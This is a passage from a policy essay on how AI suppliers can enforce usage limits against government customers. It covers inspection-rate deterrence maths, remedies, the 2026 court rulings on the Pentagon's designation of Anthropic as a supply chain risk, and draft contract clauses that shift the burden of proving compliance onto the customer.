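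4. Let people identify the evidence by date, account or log entry, so that they need not copy secret material. The recipient should have the right to open the sealed log and check.
5. Treat the loss of a clearance or a posting as possible retaliation, and require the agency to justify it to someone outside the project.
6. Set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the recipient to send the supplier one of the three standard statements that an on-site monitor would use.
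7. Publish the number of reports each year, unless the total would itself reveal something secret.

The log entry lets the recipient check an alarm easily, which Cameron and Gordon found essential for voters. It also protects the agency against a false accusation from an employee with a grudge.

Both sides should test the channel before relying on it, because reports can fail to reach the right people, as calls to New York's 311 hotline did. A cleared tester could submit a harmless practice report every few months and record whether it reached someone able to open the log. Even if a real report gets through, both recipients may lack the power to make the agency stop, so the contract has to specify what the supplier may do after receiving a statement of a suspected breach.

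## Setting inspection rates, penalties and remedies

When an overseer finds a breach or learns of one from an employee, the consequences must outweigh what the overseen party gained from it. How often the overseer must inspect depends on the gain from a breach (*g*), the penalty if the breach is discovered (*F*), and the probability that a single inspection detects it (*d*).

### The deterrence condition

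Suppose the agency in the invented example gains 10 from a month of prohibited requests and pays a penalty of 30 if the supplier catches it, in any unit of money. If the supplier inspects a given month with probability *q*, an agency in breach expects to pay *q* × *d* × *F*. A breach stops being worthwhile when that exceeds *g*, so the condition for deterrence is:

*q* > *g* ÷ (*d* × *F*)

An inspector who reads 30,000 random requests has a detection probability of about 0.95. To deter the agency, the supplier then has to inspect in more than 10 ÷ (0.95 × 30) = 35 percent of months, or a little over four times a year. An inspector who reads only 1,000 requests has a detection probability of about 0.1, and the same formula gives 333 percent. Even if the supplier inspected every month, the agency's expected penalty would be only 3, against a gain of 10, so no schedule of these smaller inspections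 can deter it.

The table shows the share of months the supplier must inspect when the gain is 10.

| Detection probability | Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible | Impossible | 83% |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 67% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 35% | 9% |

With a penalty of 30, *q* × *d* has to exceed one third, and the supplier can achieve that with less reading by checking a small sample every month than by checking a large one in some months. A sample of 4,050 requests has a 33.4 percent chance of including a prohibited one and takes about 68 hours to read. Reading 30,000 requests in 35 percent of months takes an average of 175 hours a month. Large samples are less efficient because the inspector has usually found a prohibited request before reaching the later ones. If each visit requires days of preparation, though, a few large inspections may still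 take less time overall.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for a public agency:

- The agency knows the inspection rate and weighs gains against penalties. Officials who believe that a project will save lives may ignore the penalty, while those who fear for their careers may need less deterring.
- The agency keeps its gain when the supplier catches it. If it has to give up the gain as well, the required rate falls to *g* ÷ (*d* × (*F* + *g*)), or 26 percent with the better check.
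- A compliant agency never pays. If the check wrongly flags compliant agencies with probability *f*, and they pay too, *d* − *f* replaces *d* in the formula. When the two are equal, compliance gains the agency nothing.
- The penalty hurts whoever chose to breach. A fine paid from an agency's budget may not trouble the official who gave the order.
- Every detected breach leads to a penalty.

### When the inspector also chooses

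An inspector who expects compliance will be tempted to save the cost of inspecting. Game theorists have studied this problem, which they call an inspection game, since the 1960s, originally to help verify arms control.

Suppose an inspection costs the supplier 2, and a month of breaches costs it 20 unless it detects them. If the agency breaches in a share *p* of months, an inspection saves the supplier *p* × 0.95 × 20 on average, which exceeds the cost of inspecting only if *p* is above 10.5 percent. If the agency breached more often than that, the supplier would always inspect, and the agency would stop. The supplier would then have no reason to inspect, and the agency would start again. The only stable outcome is that the supplier inspects 35 percent of months at random and the agency breaches in 10.5 percent of them.

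In this outcome, a higher penalty does not reduce breaches. If the penalty doubled to 60, the supplier would respond by halving its inspection rate to 17.5 percent, and the agency would still breach in 10.5 percent of months. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the breaches.

The supplier can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the contract requires it to inspect in 36 percent of months, the agency does best by complying every month, and the supplier spends an average of 0.72 a month. Without the commitment, the supplier loses about 2.1 a month. The commitment must hold even after a year of clean reports, when the supplier would like to stop paying for inspections.

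A fixed timetable would undermine this, because the agency could confine its breaches to months with no scheduled inspection. With retained logs, the parties can hold a random draw after each month ends, when the agency can no longer change what it did. These results apply to players who calculate well, so they are a better guide to an effect's direction than to its size.

The supplier must also be willing to impose the penalty. A supplier that would lose its largest customer by doing so may ignore a violation, and the customer knows this. If an arbitrator imposes the penalty automatically, the supplier no longer has that choice.

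### Who decides that a breach occurred

If an arbitrator upholds only half of the inspector's findings, the agency pays the penalty half as often, and the required inspection rate doubles from 35 to 70 percent. If the arbitrator upholds fewer than about 35 percent, even a 100 percent inspection rate would not deter violations. If the agency judges its own case, it may never pay a penalty.

This problem is central to the procurement lawyer Tillipman's critique of the Pentagon's AI agreements in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Tillipman argued that an explicit ban and a reference to existing law can look alike but give different parties the authority to interpret them. Three phrases in the department's standard terms and OpenAI's published contract illustrate this.

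Under "any lawful use", the government decides what is lawful, often alone at the moment of use. The government and the supplier may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, requires of an AI system. But the government can change its interpretation, and the supplier would then have to dispute the change, which may take months or years.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" comes before OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance. It could reinforce the ban or limit it to what those laws already forbid. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, under which the phrase refers to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies.

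The word "intentionally" narrows the same ban, because the department can describe information about Americans as an incidental result of another task. Tillipman proposes either defining surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or having such results trigger a procedure. In the invented example, any answer containing personal details of more than 50 residents could require a log entry and a review, and two people could agree on whether an answer met that condition.

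Small changes of wording can matter as much. According to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 March to say that the two sides were "very close" and that the department needed one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". Michael did not explain why in the email. One plausible reason is that "only as permitted under" would require a law authorising each use, whereas "in accordance with" could allow anything the law does not forbid. Buying Americans' location data would be much easier to defend under the department's wording.

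Explicit bans have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the party using the system always interprets them first. The drafter mainly has to decide who reviews that interpretation, how soon, and whether the disputed use continues in the meantime.

The type of contract determines some of these terms by default. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep performing and claim money later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules, in which the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction, but Tillipman noted that OpenAI had not said what type of agreement it had.

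At 100 prohibited requests a month, 1,800 would occur during an 18-month dispute. An arbitrator who ruled within ten working days would reduce that to about 50, and a rule suspending the disputed use until then would reduce it further.

### Remedies by speed

| Remedy | When it takes effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Before the user gets an answer | The model recognising the request |
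| Suspension | Within minutes if the supplier hosts the model | Detection, and control of access |
| Termination | After a notice period, and often a long transition | A right to terminate, and a customer that can manage without the system |
| Damages | After months or years | Proof of breach and of the supplier's own loss |
| Fines | After months or years | A regulator with jurisdiction |

Of these remedies, only refusal can prevent the first prohibited use even if no one detects it. It is much less likely to stop a forbidden project whose requests look like an ordinary audit.

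Suspension is the best remedy for a use that needs investigation, because the supplier can reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. If the system runs on the customer's own servers, however, the supplier can suspend it only with the customer's cooperation or a technical means of cutting access.

Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If the agency secretly tracks protesters, the protesters suffer the harm, and the supplier may struggle to prove that it lost anything. A contract can fix the sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that serves only to punish, so the formula's *F* of 30 may be hard to obtain from a contract alone. Regulators can impose larger penalties, such as the EU's fines on model providers, but most suppliers and customers have no regulator to enforce the limits in their contracts.

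Termination means withdrawing the technology, usually after someone has discovered the harm, and it may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude, which was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign through a Palantir system. If Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would reportedly have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

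According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Three days later, he announced that contractors had to stop dealing with Anthropic, but that the company would continue serving the department for up to six months. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

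A customer's dependence therefore has two opposing effects on deterrence. Losing the system would hurt a dependent customer more, which raises *F*, but the customer will also fight harder to keep it, which makes the loss less likely. A supplier can keep the threat of losing the system credible by requiring the customer to have a tested alternative ready, which also protects the customer against an outage.

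### The California judgment

The two rulings on Anthropic concern the government's power over a supplier that insists on limits. Hegseth relied on two statutes to designate the company a supply chain risk, and each led to a separate case.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the first statute, Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that the department had skipped required steps and acted arbitrarily. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

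The evidence for the designation was thin. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Before the dispute, while the same two limits were in force, the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, based partly on the company's statements to the press.

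Lin ruled for Anthropic but rejected its argument that the president's directive had violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk reports that the judgment covered termination orders from eight other agencies but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. As a precedent, the judgment protects a supplier from punishment for criticising its customer, but it does not oblige the customer to accept the supplier's limits.

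### The appeal ruling in Washington

The second designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in the ordinary sense. Anthropic argued that Congress had saboteurs in mind, but the majority replied that the statute concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon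 in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The statute also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Ordinary contract termination looks like an obvious less intrusive option. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The court also doubted that the designation had done much extra damage to Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

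Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that was willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considered unreasonable. Her reading better explains why Congress included the hostile words. But the text also gives the majority some support, because the 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to an "adversary".

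That difference makes the two statutory rulings compatible. The courts disagreed more directly about the motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Both motives could have been present. The rejected term easily explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why Hegseth announced that contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all, even on work unrelated to the military.

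The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

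The litigation also shows that courts are slow even when they expedite a case. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly, and its decision still came 200 days after Anthropic filed.

### What the ruling means for technical enforcement

A model's trained refusals still work on a network the supplier cannot see, and in Washington they became grounds for excluding the supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also relied on Anthropic's ability to supply updates, even though the department has to approve them.

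The National Law Review article warns that ordinary features could now count as risks. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that issues updates could "manipulate" the product. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, has similar concerns. Such designations would not be automatic, because the head of an agency must still determine in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. After this ruling, however, a supplier should not expect a court to examine those findings very closely.

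Relying on the contract alone offers limited protection, because the court also counted the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation against Anthropic.

Replacing refusals with monitoring may not help either. The statutory definition includes extracting data and acting "so as to surveil" a product's use, so a future secretary could argue that it covers a feed that sends prompts to the supplier. Neither court ruled on this. A monthly statement that the customer releases would be safer than a feed that the supplier controls.

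The customer's earlier consent is also weak protection, since the department worked with Anthropic's two limits for about a year before objecting to them. The department has agreed to OpenAI's safety stack, but Tillipman points out that Hegseth's January strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. That wording could cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

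A supplier that keeps technical restrictions for a US defence customer should list each one in the contract, let the customer test it before deployment, and agree on a quick way to resolve mistaken refusals. These steps would reduce the uncertainty that worried the court, but the supplier could still face a designation. That risk gives suppliers that depend on defence work a strong reason to drop the restrictions.

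### Whether suppliers should hold such rights

The Pentagon objects that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier makes this uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

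Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and replied that Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology case by case. The company said it based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that the department could choose another supplier. This reply is strongest on autonomous weapons, where the manufacturer may know more about reliability than the customer does. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was that the law had not caught up with AI, which is a political judgement.

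The two sides also describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, which is not sympathetic to Anthropic, reports that the company permits weapons development but not lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The usage policy described in the California judgment also allowed offensive cyber operations. Michael may have had other terms in mind, but "veto power" misleadingly describes two fixed limits that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce once the model was running. The term is more accurate if Anthropic did want the department to call for permission during an operation, as Michael alleges.

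Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Suppliers also compete with each other, and Altman expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

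Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change it in private. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed within days, after public protest, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, so a customer could not escape a limit by switching suppliers. Amodei has also called for regulation of all the leading American developers.

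Legislation is the better way to decide what the military may do with AI. It would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives, and suppliers would no longer lose business by insisting on limits. But Congress may act slowly or choose weaker limits than a supplier would. A statute would also need to include a way to reveal how the military uses AI, because judges cannot rule on a secret use that nobody brings before them. Until Congress passes such a law, a supplier may reasonably refuse to sell its product for a particular use, but it has a much weaker case for deciding about individual operations.

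### Clauses for a weak overseer

An overseer with little information and little bargaining power should avoid remedies that require it to discover a breach, accuse a powerful customer and then win the dispute, so the clauses below require the customer to act first. They assume an arbitrator with access to the necessary records. A lawyer should adapt them to local law.

1. Proof of compliance. Within ten working days of the end of each month, a named official of the overseen party certifies that it kept to every limit and supplies the evidence listed in the schedule. Until the arbitrator accepts the certificate, compliance for that month is unproven. A knowingly false certificate is a separate breach.
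2. Expiry. Permission to use the system ends 90 days after the end of the last month with an accepted certificate. In an emergency, the overseen party may extend it once, by 30 days, if it sends written reasons to the arbitrator and to the inspector general or an equivalent body.
3. Missing records. If required records for any period are missing, altered or unreadable, the arbitrator presumes that a breach occurred in that period. The overseen party can rebut the presumption with other evidence. If it does not, it pays the same penalty as for a proven breach.

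The agency has to prove compliance because it holds the evidence. If the arbitrator finds the case evenly balanced, the agency loses rather than the supplier. Nobody can prove directly that a prohibited request never happened, so the schedule has to name evidence the agency can produce, such as a signed hardware report for each listed server, an authorisation for every request about a list of people, and a cleared reader's report on a random sample. The certificate also gives the overseer an easier case to bring, since showing that an official signed a false statement about the number of servers may be easier than showing what those servers were for.

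Automatic expiry means the supplier doesn't have to accuse anyone. Any use after the expiry date is unlicensed, whatever its purpose, and a date is easier to establish than a purpose. A technical lock would enforce the date more reliably, but a hospital could lose a system that patients need, and after the Washington ruling a lock on a US defence system could count as a supply chain risk. A purely legal expiry is safer for such customers, although the files will keep working after the date.

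The penalty for missing records has to match the penalty for a breach, or the agency can do better by deleting the evidence. Suppose the penalty for a missing log were only 5. The agency could gain 10 from a breach, delete that month's log and still have a net gain of at least 5, even if the supplier inspected every month. With a penalty of 30, the agency gains nothing by deleting the log. Because the supplier notices a missing log at every inspection, inspecting just over a third of months is then enough to deter a breach followed by deletion as well.

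Honest customers also lose data. If the agency's logs failed by accident in one month out of 100, and the agency could never prove its innocence, the clause would cost it about 0.1 a month on average at that inspection rate. Keeping a second, encrypted copy with a custodian would remove most of that risk.

A customer with many other suppliers may reject all three clauses. The clause on missing records is the most important to keep, because it puts little burden on an honest customer and the other two cannot work without records.
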